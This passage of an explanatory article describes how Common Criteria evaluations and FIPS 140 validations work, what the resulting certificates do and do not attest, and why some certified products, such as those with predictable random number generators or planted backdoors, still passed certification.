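# Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certification, and the certified products that contained hidden flaws

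## What does a government security certificate say about a product?

Governments use Common Criteria and FIPS 140 to judge the security of the information technology they buy. Common Criteria is an international standard for examining products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards against security claims the vendor wrote beforehand. FIPS 140, a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that Canada also uses, covers the part of a product that performs cryptography, including encryption, signing and key generation. In both schemes, a laboratory examines the product, a government body reviews the laboratory's findings, and a public certificate is issued. This process is usually called "evaluation" under Common Criteria and "validation" under FIPS 140.

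Researchers and vendors later found serious weaknesses in several certified products. Some produced random numbers that an outsider could predict, others let attackers recover their secret keys, and the ScreenOS software in Juniper's firewalls contained code that an intruder had planted. Whether the certification schemes failed in those cases depends partly on what the certificates covered, which was less than the word "certified" suggests.

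### The chain from vendor to buyer

A government office buying a firewall usually cannot check the product's security itself. The vendor usually keeps the source code secret, the code may run to millions of lines, and few offices employ anyone who could judge the cryptography in it. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), before 1995 each office assessed encryption products for itself without standard requirements, so every office needed some expertise and vendors had to support repeated assessments.

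Both schemes rely on a chain of trust. A standards body writes the requirements. A vendor builds a product to meet them, documents it and hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the product and writes a report. A government body reviews the report and signs the certificate. For FIPS 140, that body is the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. For Common Criteria in the United States, it is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) founded in 1997.

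The buyer examines nothing and depends on every step of the certification process. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit report for the US Congress, explains that a vendor could take its product to any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiated the price with the one it picked. The report also notes that accreditation is a finding that a laboratory is competent and follows the standards, but does not guarantee how well the laboratory performs.

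### What the schemes cover, and who requires them

Common Criteria can cover almost any IT product with security functions. The vendor writes a security target, a document that sets out what the product protects, against whom and under which assumptions, and the laboratory examines the product against it. Buyers can influence this document through protection profiles, which are reusable sets of requirements for one type of product. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) describes evaluation against such profiles as the current US approach. The scheme grades the depth of an evaluation from 1 to 7, but at every level a certificate covers only one version of one product. For example, NSA's *CSfC Components List*, a catalogue of commercial products for protecting classified data, lists version 9.3.3 of EJBCA Enterprise, a program that issues digital certificates,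 as evaluated at the laboratory DEKRA, with a date of 23 January 2026. Ten of the 18 agencies that told GAO about buying evaluated products remarked that those on the US list were not the most current.

FIPS 140 is narrower and covers the cryptographic module, which is the chip, circuit board or software library that holds the keys and runs the algorithms. A boundary separates the module from the rest of the product, and the laboratory tests what is inside it at one of four security levels. A phone, a web server and a voting machine may all contain the same validated library, but the certificate covers only the library in each. The lag between release and certification can be long here too. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used library, came out in April 2025, and its cryptographic component received a certificate about 19 months later (Hurst 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum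 cryptography?*). Customers who use the library as part of a vendor's product must then also wait for the vendor's next release.

FIPS 140 is mandatory for every US federal agency that uses cryptography to secure its information and operations, according to Cooper and Schaffer's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, the text of the current standard. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, agencies must regard non-validated cryptography as "providing no protection to the information or data", so anything encrypted with it counts as plain text. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security only recommends validated modules to government departments. Other US bodies have written FIPS 140 into their own rules. Under the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026), a voting system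 that a manufacturer submits for federal testing from January 2027 must contain a module with an active certificate.

Fewer US buyers are required to buy Common Criteria products. CNSS Policy 11, issued by the interagency Committee on National Security Systems, applies to anyone who buys commercial security products to protect information on national security systems, which hold classified information or serve intelligence work. Those products must comply with NIAP's programme and, where applicable, FIPS 140, so a firewall or a VPN gateway (a device that encrypts traffic between sites) may carry both certificates. Other agencies may choose to buy evaluated products, and ten of those that GAO surveyed had done so.

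Certification is voluntary under European Union law unless a specific act requires it. The rules on electronic signatures require it for devices that hold a person's key for a "qualified" signature, which has the same legal force as a handwritten one. In 2016 the European Commission named Common Criteria as the standard for such devices when signers keep them themselves. The EU has since set up its own scheme, the EUCC, based on the same criteria. The research project sec-certs collects EUCC certificates alongside those of Common Criteria and FIPS 140.

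### Where the schemes came from

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how US policy shifted over some fifty years from funding research and system development to evaluating commercial products. Evaluation required criteria. *Computers at Risk* (National Research Council, 1991) pointed out that calling a computer system secure presupposes some criteria, stated or not. The United States issued its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, the "Orange Book", in 1983 and made it a standard in 1985. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wrote a European counterpart, the ITSEC, which the European Commission published in 1991, and Canada published its own criteria in 1993.

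A vendor with customers on both sides of the Atlantic now faced several evaluations of the same product. The six governments merged their criteria to avoid this, according to the Common Criteria Portal. The Portal dates version 1.0 to 1994. An archived US government page, *CC Documentation*, gives January 1996 for its publication and 1999 for its adoption as the international standard ISO 15408. Governments also agreed to recognise one another's evaluations. GAO counted 22 signatories in 2006, and NIAP counted 31 in 2023.

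A working group from government and industry developed FIPS 140-1, which NIST published in 1994. FIPS 140-2 replaced it in 2001. NIST reviewed the new version after five years but found no consensus on a successor until a parallel international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, was revised in 2012, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2019). FIPS 140-3, which took effect in September 2019, adopts that standard with US modifications. According to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a "Historical" list on 21 September 2026, after which agencies may keep the modules in existing systems but not put them into new ones.

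### Three claims that buyers confuse

In November 2026 NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program issued certificate 5581 to the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in the Go language. The entry lists the standard (FIPS 140-3), the overall level (1, the lowest), the approved algorithms and an expiry date in November 2031, but gives no verdict that the module is secure. It marks physical security and non-invasive security "N/A" and includes a caveat that there is "no assurance of minimum security" for keys loaded into the module from outside.

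NIST attests to conformance, meaning that the module meets stated requirements. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the evidence justifies. It can rise while the product stays the same, since a second month of testing gives the buyer more evidence about identical code. A flaw is a weakness that nobody intended, or whose origin nobody knows. A backdoor is a hidden means of access that somebody added deliberately. These terms help distinguish three claims that a buyer may read into a certificate: that the product does what its documents say, that it resists attack, and that it has no hidden function.

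Laboratories in both schemes mainly test whether a product does what its documents say. NIST's manual calls FIPS 140 validation "conformance testing". For Common Criteria, GAO reported the Committee on National Security Systems' position that a place on the list of evaluated products shows that a product has met its own security claims but does not by itself mean that the product is secure. Vendors also have some say in those claims. GAO noted that if a laboratory found a flaw in one feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation and had to fix only the flaws in what was still being evaluated.

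A product can meet every requirement in its security target and still be vulnerable to an attack the requirements didn't cover, just as a steel door can meet its specification and still be lifted off its hinges if the specification omits them. Both schemes address this in part. A Common Criteria evaluation includes a search for exploitable weaknesses, and FIPS 140 at its higher levels requires hardware to withstand physical tampering. But the laboratory searches for a limited time, using the methods known that year and assuming an attacker of a certain skill, so its verdict gives less assurance against a better attacker or a newer method.

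The hardest thing to show is that a product has no hidden functions. Suppose a login program accepts the right password, rejects ten thousand wrong ones, and also accepts one long phrase that only its author knows. It will pass any test based on its documentation, which doesn't mention the phrase. A tester would have to guess the phrase or notice the line of code that accepts it. Evaluators read source code at some levels of Common Criteria, so they may notice the line, but neither Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 certifies that a product is free of backdoors. Even a tester who finds the line may be unable to tell whether an engineer forgot to remove a test aid or an intruder planted a backdoor.

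Schemes built this way use process-based certification, which relies mainly on documents, development procedures and conformance tests, and only slightly on open-ended attempts to break the product. The test standard behind FIPS 140-3 lists, for each requirement, the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take. For Common Criteria, laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to complete the paperwork before testing could begin. One laboratory had found faults in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated.

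An advantage of written steps is that two laboratories in different countries can follow them and be expected to agree, whereas the result of an attack by a gifted team depends on the team. It is hard to see how 31 nations could accept one another's evaluations otherwise. The process also catches flaws. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluations found software flaws in nearly all products and led to two or three fixes in each, but this was the officials' own estimate, and NIAP had gathered no data on findings. Its officials blamed the lack of data on nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. Without data, nobody could compare the flaws evaluators caught with those they missed. The US government had already asked for a review, assigned to the Institute for Defense Analyses, of whether NIAP was dealing adequately with security flaws in commercial software.

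### Random numbers and side channels

Some weaknesses leave every output of a product correct, so they are hard to find by checking outputs. Predictable random numbers are the most important example.

A four-digit padlock has 10,000 combinations. A thief will need about 5,000 tries on average if the owner chose each digit by rolling a ten-sided die, but at most 366 if the owner used the day and month of a birthday. An inspector who examined only the padlock would approve it in both cases, because it is equally well made.

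A cryptographic key is like the combination to a lock, but much longer. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many to try. But the product has to generate the key itself, and a computer can't produce randomness just by following instructions. It uses a random number generator, an algorithm that stretches a short secret state, drawn from something unpredictable such as electrical noise, into a long stream of numbers. The keys are only as unpredictable as that state. If the state can take just 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, an attacker can try every possible stream on an ordinary computer, however long the keys are. An attacker who learns the state can calculate every number that follows until the generator takes in fresh noise.

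A generator's output can look random even when someone can predict it. The digits of pi from the millionth place onwards look random and do well in statistical tests, but anyone who knows the starting place can work out the next digit. Laboratories check a generator's algorithm much as they check other algorithms, by comparing its results with known answers. This confirms that the product correctly stretches its secret starting value into a longer stream, but not whether somebody else can work out the secret state.

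A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use or radiation instead of through the output. A clerk who checks a spoken password letter by letter, and rejects it at the first mistake, leaks information through timing. He takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, so a visitor with a stopwatch can find that letter in at most 26 attempts and then move on to the second. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, but she needs at most 208 attempts to find the right one, even though the clerk answers correctly every time. A chip can leak a key in a similar way if it draws slightly more current for some values of the key than for others. An attacker with a probe and enough measurements can then work out the key. FIPS 140-3 covers this kind of leak under "non-invasive security", one of the two headings marked "N/A" on the Go library's certificate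 (number 5581), so a buyer cannot learn from the certificate whether the library leaks its keys through timing.

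## How does a Common Criteria evaluation work?

The result of a Common Criteria evaluation depends largely on choices the vendor makes in the security target, before the laboratory examines the product and the national certification body reviews the laboratory's report.

### Writing the security target

A company that wants a certificate for a VPN gateway first defines the "target of evaluation", the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. This may be the whole device, or the company may leave out a component such as a remote support service. The company also chooses which configurations the evaluation covers. A customer who switches on a feature outside those configurations is running a setup that no evaluator has examined.

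Next, the company lists threats, such as a stranger on the internet trying to read the traffic, and assumptions, such as a locked server room and honest administrators. For each threat, the company must include in the security target an objective for the product or its surroundings that addresses it. The company must then turn the product's objectives into detailed requirements.

Assumptions about where a product will be used reduce the laboratory's work. According to Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual that evaluators follow, a weakness to tampering may need no further attention if the evaluation assumes that only authorised users can reach the device. A gateway certified on that assumption may be easy to tamper with in an open-plan office, and its certificate gives the buyer no assurance on that point.

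Functional requirements describe what the product must do, and assurance requirements describe what the vendor must supply and the laboratory must check. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier give an example of each in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*. Under one functional requirement, the product must be able to link every logged event to the user who caused it. Under one assurance requirement, the evaluator must carry out penetration tests, which are trial attacks, to show that the product resists an attacker of "Basic" ability. The standard sorts functional requirements into 11 classes, including audit, cryptographic support and user identification.

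The standard does not cover the quality of cryptographic algorithms. Common Criteria (2022), the introductory part of the current text, leaves any mathematical assessment of them to the national scheme. An evaluator can therefore confirm that a gateway uses the random number generator named in its security target without checking whether an outsider could predict the generator's output.

A vendor free to write its own security target can choose flattering requirements, which makes it hard for buyers to compare products. Protection profiles limit that freedom, but Kaluvuri and colleagues found that, on average across product categories, only 14% of certified products conformed to one at the time of their study. The laboratory company jtsec counted 323 conforming products out of 382, or 85%, in its *CC Statistics 2024*. The increase is large, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because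 the first is an average across categories and the second counts a single year's certificates.

### What the laboratory examines

The laboratory first evaluates the security target. If a threat has no matching objective, or an objective has no matching requirement, the vendor must correct the document.

Evaluators then read the product's design documents to see how its parts enforce the requirements and what stops an untrusted program from bypassing them. They check the user guidance and, if they have to install the product, follow only the instructions supplied with it. They examine how the vendor tracks changes to the code and delivers the product and, at higher levels, how the vendor protects its development site. They also repeat some of the vendor's tests and run their own.

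The evaluation assurance level (EAL) determines how much of this the laboratory does. Each level is a predefined package of assurance requirements that builds on the level below.

| Level | Main additions | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Description of the product's interfaces, user guidance, tests by the laboratory | Basic (AVA_VAN.1) |
| EAL2 | Outline of the design, the vendor's own test results | Basic (AVA_VAN.2) |
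| EAL3 | Security of the development site, more complete testing | Basic (AVA_VAN.2) |
| EAL4 | Detailed design, a sample of the source code | Enhanced-Basic (AVA_VAN.3) |
| EAL5 | Design in a partly formal notation, well-structured code | Moderate (AVA_VAN.4) |
| EAL6 | Mapping of all the source code to the design, a mathematical model of the security policy | High (AVA_VAN.5) |
| EAL7 | Formal design with mathematical proof, repetition of all the vendor's tests | High (AVA_VAN.5) |

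AVA_VAN, in the last column, is the part of the evaluation in which the laboratory looks for exploitable weaknesses. EAL1 to EAL3 all assume an attacker of the same ability, so a product at EAL3 comes with better evidence than one at EAL1 but doesn't have to withstand a more capable attacker. A vendor can also add single requirements to a level, marked with a plus sign. For example, a chip maker may choose EAL5 and add AVA_VAN.5, so that the laboratory tests the chip against the strongest attacker without demanding the full evidence for EAL6.

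In 2024, jtsec counted 61 products at EAL4, 75 at EAL5, 49 at EAL6 and one at EAL7. Another 148 had been evaluated against a protection profile with no EAL.

### Searching for weaknesses

Evaluators first look for what an attacker could learn from published research papers, conference proceedings, specialist magazines and the web. They then search the vendor's documents for ways to bypass the protection, tamper with it, attack it directly, monitor it for leaks or exploit misuse. At AVA_VAN.3, which comes with EAL4, they also use the design and a sample of the source code to form hypotheses about likely flaws. For instance, an interface that seems unusually complicated may deserve a closer look even if nobody has found a flaw in it.

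Evaluators work from a list of possible weaknesses. They cross off those that the evaluation's assumptions rule out and put the most serious first. They then write a test for each remaining weakness, in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it. They may improvise further tests as they learn more.

At AVA_VAN.2, evaluators assume an attacker with Basic ability, and the manual doesn't expect them to test for weaknesses that take more ability to exploit. If they happen to find one, the product still passes and can be certified, and they record the weakness in their report to the certification body as a "residual vulnerability". FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish scheme, requires them to report such weaknesses only if they are one category above the assumed attacker's ability, because evaluators will usually not notice harder ones.

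### Scoring an attack

The evaluator decides whether a weakness counts by estimating how hard it would be to exploit. The evaluator adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product's design, access to the product and equipment the attack requires, and a higher total means a harder attack.

Smart cards have their own tables, and the EU's cybersecurity agency publishes them in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Unlike the general method, they score an attack in two phases. Identification means working out the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation means repeating it on another card, usually by a different person following written instructions. The evaluator adds the points for both phases. For time, the points are:

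| Time needed | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| Over four months, if measurements support the estimate | 6 | 10 |

GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) reproduces the bands that convert this total into a rating. A card gets no rating if its easiest attack scores 15 or less. A score of 16 to 20 means the card resists a Basic attacker, 21 to 24 an Enhanced-Basic one, 25 to 30 a Moderate one, and 31 or more a High one.

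Suppose a team needs three weeks to work out how to extract a card's key by measuring its power use. A thief with the team's instructions then needs an afternoon for each stolen card. Time scores 3 points for identification and 3 for exploitation. If the other factors add 20, the total is 26, so the card resists a Moderate attacker and passes AVA_VAN.4 but fails AVA_VAN.5. If the manufacturer adds a countermeasure whose only effect is to make the thief spend six weeks on each card, exploitation time scores 8 points instead of 3, the total rises to 31, and the card passes AVA_VAN.5.

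The score also depends on what the attacker gains. If every card holds the same master key and the team extracts it, the attack gets no exploitation points, because the instructions can include the key.

These numbers involve judgement. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out, and they are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. The vendor can challenge their score, and if the two can't agree, the certification body decides. A difference of one or two points may change the result.

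Time also adds less to the score than a buyer might expect. An attack that takes a year to develop gets only one more identification point than one that takes two months. A product's score can fall after certification, because evaluators stop awarding points for the effort of inventing an attack technique once the certification bodies treat it as established. An identical card may then fail a test that it passed a few years earlier.

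### Reusing a chip's certificate

A bank card or passport usually combines a chip from one company with software from another. Testing the chip again for every card would be slow and expensive, so the standard allows a "composite evaluation". The laboratory relies on the chip's existing certificate and concentrates on the software and how it works with the chip.

The laboratory that evaluated the chip prepares a report for the card's evaluators. It describes the attacks the laboratory considered, the tests it ran and how well the chip's countermeasures worked. The evaluators use the report to check that the card's software follows the chip's security guidance and doesn't undo its protection. They can repeat the process for each layer of software, first for the operating system and then for a payment or passport application.

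According to ENISA, attack testing should take about three person-months for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 and one to three for a composite product. Certified chips are widely reused, and the protection profile for security chips was the most popular in 2024, with 80 certified products. But a flaw that the first laboratory misses can end up in every card built on the chip, as happened with some chips that failed after high-level evaluation.

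### Reading a certificate: Windows 2000

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 and publicised the result heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). To understand what this meant, a buyer had to look first at the product, then at the requirements, and only then at the level.

The product was Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one patch. The requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, with some additions. The profile assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and is meant to stop "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It expressly excludes determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers, and it doesn't fully cover malicious developers or administrators. EAL4 describes how closely the laboratory checked that Windows met those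 requirements.

Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the requirements made the certificate almost worthless. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he wrote that the profile amounted to telling owners not to connect the computer to the internet, use e-mail or install software from anyone they didn't fully trust. A buyer could learn nothing from an EAL alone, he wrote, because a program that reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to a customer who needs it black. A higher level would only have given more confidence that Windows met a weak set of requirements.

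This argument is strong because it rests on the profile's own words. Shapiro also conceded that the profile was the most complete one then standardised for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect. Evaluators at EAL4 now search a sample of the source code and run penetration tests, so his second criticism, that an EAL4 evaluation checks paperwork and need not examine the software at all, is overstated as a description of the current method.

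Others questioned Shapiro's reading at the time. On a cryptography mailing list, Jim Hughes pointed out that the profile described an environment with a "moderate level of risk", which sounds like more than the risk from a casual attacker. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, replied that the wording was unfortunate and that the Common Criteria community tended towards "grade inflation" because it feared people would see assurance as impossibly hard. Adam Shostack objected that businesses considered EAL4 systems good enough for serious use. Shapiro agreed, but said frequent break-ins showed the businesses were wrong.

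Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, thought Shapiro was broadly right but that readers overstated what an EAL shows about security. He added that protection profiles were optional and hadn't caught on as their designers probably expected, partly because independent groups needed so much time and effort to write them.

### Recognition between countries and the US move to profiles

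The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement limits how far governments must accept one another's certificates. The limit was EAL4 until 2014, when a revision lowered the general limit to EAL2. Members accept assurance above EAL2, up to EAL4, only if the evaluation follows a "collaborative" protection profile, written by an international group of vendors, laboratories and governments. For example, if a French EAL5 certificate doesn't use such a profile, the United States has to recognise only the part of the evaluation that corresponds to EAL2. A group of European countries kept a separate agreement that recognised higher levels, particularly for smart cards.

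The United States had already begun to move away from EALs. In 2009 its scheme was still certifying two Windows releases at EAL4+, according to Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+*. By 2024 all 73 US certificates that jtsec counted used a protection profile with no EAL. France, Germany and the Netherlands issued most of the certificates at EAL4 and above, many of them for chips and cards.

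A US profile for network devices lists the functions that a product must have and the tests that a laboratory must run on each. Many such profiles require "exact conformance", which means the vendor can't add claims beyond the profile. This makes results easier to compare and gives the vendor less influence over what is tested. But whoever writes the profile must anticipate the important threats, because every laboratory that follows the list may miss a weakness that the tests don't cover. High-EAL evaluations give skilled evaluators more freedom in how they attack the product, but they take longer and depend more on the individual team.

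### The 2022 edition and the European scheme

The 2022 edition of the standard, CC:2022, brought these practices into the main text. It added exact conformance, rules for composite products and a framework for writing detailed tests for particular technologies. It also allows different parts of a product to have different assurance requirements. Some requirements became stricter. According to ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), a vendor that must supply a mathematical model now has to cover the product's entire security functionality.

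The changeover from version 3.1 has been slow. Evaluations under that version generally had to start by 30 June 2024, but vendors may base new security targets on old protection profiles until the end of 2027, according to the Common Criteria Portal. Updated profiles have come late, and IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, will accept applications under certain old profiles until six months after their replacements appear. In March 2026 the users' forum CCUF (2026) complained to the responsible ISO committee that people applying the new edition also had to consult 263 pages of corrections and interpretations. Two months later ISO published a fifth edition of the standard's first part, which mainly revises terminology and corrects mistakes, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

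In the European Union, the EUCC is replacing the national Common Criteria schemes. TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ* gives the Dutch scheme's last dates as February 2025 for applications and February 2026 for new certificates. ENISA's public list, *Documents*, includes EUCC certificates, security targets and evaluation reports from late 2025. The EUCC grades AVA_VAN.1 and 2 as "substantial" and AVA_VAN.3 to 5 as "high". An EUCC certificate is valid in every member state, normally for up to five years.

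EUCC also gives vendors duties after certification, under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/482. A vendor must give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities and have a procedure for handling them. When it learns of one that may affect the certified product, it must analyse the impact, rescoring the attack if necessary, and report to the certification body. The report covers the risk, whether a fix is possible and what the fix might be. If the vendor doesn't deal with the problem, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

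A buyer under EUCC can therefore expect someone to reconsider a certificate when a new attack appears, but the vendor makes the first assessment and has an interest in keeping the certificate. How the older schemes handle product changes and who pays the laboratory both help explain why evaluators missed particular flaws.

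## How does a FIPS 140 validation work?

A vendor has less freedom under FIPS 140 than under Common Criteria, because every module at a given level must meet the same requirements. But the vendor still decides which part of its product is the cryptographic module.

### Drawing the boundary

A company that wants to sell a VPN gateway to a US agency can draw the boundary around the whole device. The laboratory must then consider the enclosure, the ports and all the software inside. The company can instead draw the boundary around one software library that encrypts data and generates keys. This gives the laboratory less to test, but the certificate doesn't cover the program that calls the library and handles the keys it returns.

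Vendors submit both whole products and single components for validation. The modules NIST listed as under review on 30 November 2026 ranged from whole Juniper firewalls to a Qualcomm component that only generates random numbers.

The vendor describes the module in a security policy, which NIST publishes with the certificate. The policy is closer to a manual than to a Common Criteria security target, which sets the requirements for the evaluation. It shows the module's boundary, lists the algorithms and self-tests, and names the hardware and operating systems on which the laboratory tested the module. Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University says in an interview in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026) that such documents are usually up to about 100 pages long.

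The policy also explains how to run the module in "approved mode", in which it uses only algorithms that NIST accepts. The certificate applies only in this mode. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) reports one unnamed sales engineer's estimate that over 90% of customers who buy validated hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that hold keys for other computers, switch this mode off. The true share may be quite different.

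A customer can also leave the tested configuration without changing the module, Hurst explains, by running a validated library on an operating system kernel that the laboratory didn't test. NIST allows a vendor or user to affirm, under certain conditions, that the library still works there, but no laboratory has checked that it does.

### Testing the algorithms

Algorithms are tested under a separate scheme, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program. A NIST server supplies inputs, the laboratory or vendor runs the code on them, and the server compares the outputs with the correct ones. If they match, NIST issues a validation number, which is listed on the module's certificate. The Go library's certificate lists A8028 for both AES encryption and the random number generator.

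This is a known-answer test. In a toy example, a standard might generate each new random number by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding 3 and keeping the last two digits. Starting from 5, a program that follows the standard produces 38, 69 and 86, and passes. If the programmer adds 2 by mistake, the program produces 37, 61 and 29, and fails.

The pass shows that this code computes this function, at least for the inputs tested, but not that the function is safe. This one is useless for making keys. The number after 86 is 5, so the sequence starts again, and every other starting value also comes back within four steps. Anyone who sees one number can calculate the rest. The test can't detect this because the expected answers come from the same function. For the same reason, a correct implementation of Dual_EC, a generator that NIST approved and later withdrew, could pass even if somebody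 knew the secret that made its output predictable.

A pass also doesn't show that the product calls the tested code. A gateway could contain a tested generator but make its keys with another one. Hurst notes that a single program may contain several copies of OpenSSL, using one for web connections and another to encrypt storage. A customer who can't rebuild the program has to ask the manufacturer which copy each operation uses.

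NIST's *CAVP Testing* (2016) offers sample inputs and answers so that developers can check a random number generator informally, but NIST doesn't accept these checks as validation. A program could pass a test with published answers by storing them. Some approved algorithms have had no official test, and for those NIST has relied on the vendor's statement that the code is correct.

### The laboratory's checks and the four levels

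The laboratory then checks the whole module against the standard's requirements, which cover 11 areas, including interfaces, user roles, physical security and key handling. Testers compare the security policy with the design and source code, operate the module and try to trigger its error states. If the module is hardware, they also examine its case and, at higher security levels, try to get through it.

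The requirements increase over four levels:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, self-tests and ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and a login for each role, such as operator or administrator |
| 3 | Erasure of keys when someone opens the case, a login for each person, and protection for keys that enter or leave the module |
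| 4 | An enclosure that detects intrusion from any side, protection against faults induced by abnormal voltage or temperature, and a login with more than one factor |

The same technology can hold certificates at different levels. WinMagic (2026), which makes disk-encryption software, says it received one at Level 1 and another at Level 2 in 2006. The laboratory rates each area separately, and the lowest rating becomes the overall level. One Apple module in NIST's queue is at Level 2 overall but Level 3 for physical security.

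Higher levels mainly protect the keys from someone with physical access to the device. The algorithm tests are the same at Level 1 and Level 4, so a Level 4 module may resist drilling but still have a predictable random number generator that lets an attacker calculate its keys. FIPS 140 also has no general counterpart to AVA_VAN, the part of a Common Criteria evaluation in which evaluators search the product for exploitable weaknesses.

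FIPS 140-3 kept the four levels. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes. Many of the differences are procedural, because the requirements and test methods now come from international standards. In practice, a module must now indicate when it is performing an approved service, and side channels, which FIPS 140-2 covered under "mitigation of other attacks", now have their own heading.

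### Self-tests and the continuous test

The laboratory tests one copy of the module, but a customer's copy may be damaged or may fail years later, so each copy has to test itself.

When a cryptographic module starts, it calculates a check value over its own code and compares the result with a stored value. This detects accidental damage but gives less protection against an intruder, who may be able to replace both the code and the stored value. The module also runs known-answer tests on its algorithms, using built-in inputs and answers. If a test fails, the module must enter an error state and stop performing cryptography. FIPS 140-2 required all of these tests at start-up, whereas FIPS 140-3 lets a module postpone an algorithm's test until just before the algorithm is first used.

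A module's self-tests cover less than the laboratory's tests. A 2017 notice in NIST's *Archived Notices* required laboratories to test RSA signatures, a common type of digital signature, at every key length that the module offered and an official test covered. The module could run its own known-answer test at any one approved length, so a fault that affected only the longest keys might go unnoticed in a customer's copy.

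FIPS 140-2 also required a continuous test for random number generators. The module saved the first block of output without using it, then compared each new block with the one before and reported an error if they were identical. A working generator producing 16-bit blocks would fail by chance about once in 65,536 comparisons, and much more rarely with longer blocks.

The continuous test detects a generator that has stuck on one value, a fault that does occur in hardware, but it detects almost nothing else. The toy generator that produces 5, 38, 69, 86 and then 5 again would always pass, because no number is the same as the one before it. A generator whose secret state an attacker knows would normally pass too, since its consecutive blocks also differ.

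### Checking where the randomness comes from

In a known-answer test, the tester supplies the random number generator's starting value. A product in use has to take that value from electrical noise or another unpredictable source. Entropy source validation checks this source.

Entropy here measures how hard a value is to guess. NIST's standard for entropy sources, SP 800-90B, uses the most cautious version, min-entropy:

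H = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability of the likeliest value. A fair coin has p = 1/2, so each toss gives 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four gives only 0.415 bits. A module that needs 256 bits must therefore collect at least 617 tosses of the biased coin, compared with 256 of the fair one.

The vendor first explains why the device's noise source should be unpredictable and estimates its entropy. The laboratory then analyses at least a million samples of raw noise. It also restarts the source 1,000 times and takes 1,000 samples after each restart, because a source might produce varied numbers but repeat the same ones whenever the device is switched on. The laboratory estimates the entropy with several statistical methods, and the source is credited with no more than the lowest estimate, including the vendor's.

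Testers need the raw noise because later processing can hide a bad source. If a device counts 1, 2, 3 and scrambles each number with a good hash function, the results look random. Even tests on raw data can't distinguish true noise from a well-made imitation, so the vendor's explanation matters, and testing may not reveal an error in it.

FIPS 140-3 replaces the comparison of neighbouring blocks with tests on the raw noise while the product runs. One test counts identical samples in a row. For a source credited with 1 bit of entropy per sample, a typical setting raises an alarm after 21 in a row, which a healthy source would produce about once in a million attempts. Another test raises an alarm if one value appears too often within a fixed number of samples.

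NIST made compliance with SP 800-90B, which covers entropy sources, compulsory for FIPS 140-2 submissions after 7 November 2020. Separate certificates for entropy sources did not exist then, but vendors can now obtain one and use it to support several modules. wolfSSL, which makes cryptographic libraries, has a certificate for a source that works entirely in software and relies on it for its FIPS submissions, according to its *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 with Post-Quantum Cryptography Available Now* (2026).

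### The government's review

NIST's *IUT List* names the modules that laboratories are testing, but at this stage the programme has no detailed information about them and doesn't know when their reports will arrive.

Once a report arrives, the module goes on a second list to await review. The laboratory must pay NIST's fee before a reviewer can start. From October 2018 the fee for a new module was $8,000 at Level 1 and $10,000 at higher levels, plus another $3,000 or $4,000 if a complex or poor report took extra time. US and Canadian reviewers read the report and send comments to the laboratory, which may have to consult the vendor or do more tests. When the reviewers are satisfied, NIST lists the module and publishes its certificate and security policy.

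The reviewers don't judge whether the vendor is trustworthy. In 2018 NIST said it validated modules from any company in any country, even though a new US law restricted federal agencies' dealings with certain named companies. One of those companies, the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, had a module in the queue in November 2026. If the module passes, its certificate will be valid but won't make it eligible for federal purchase.

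### Active, historical and revoked

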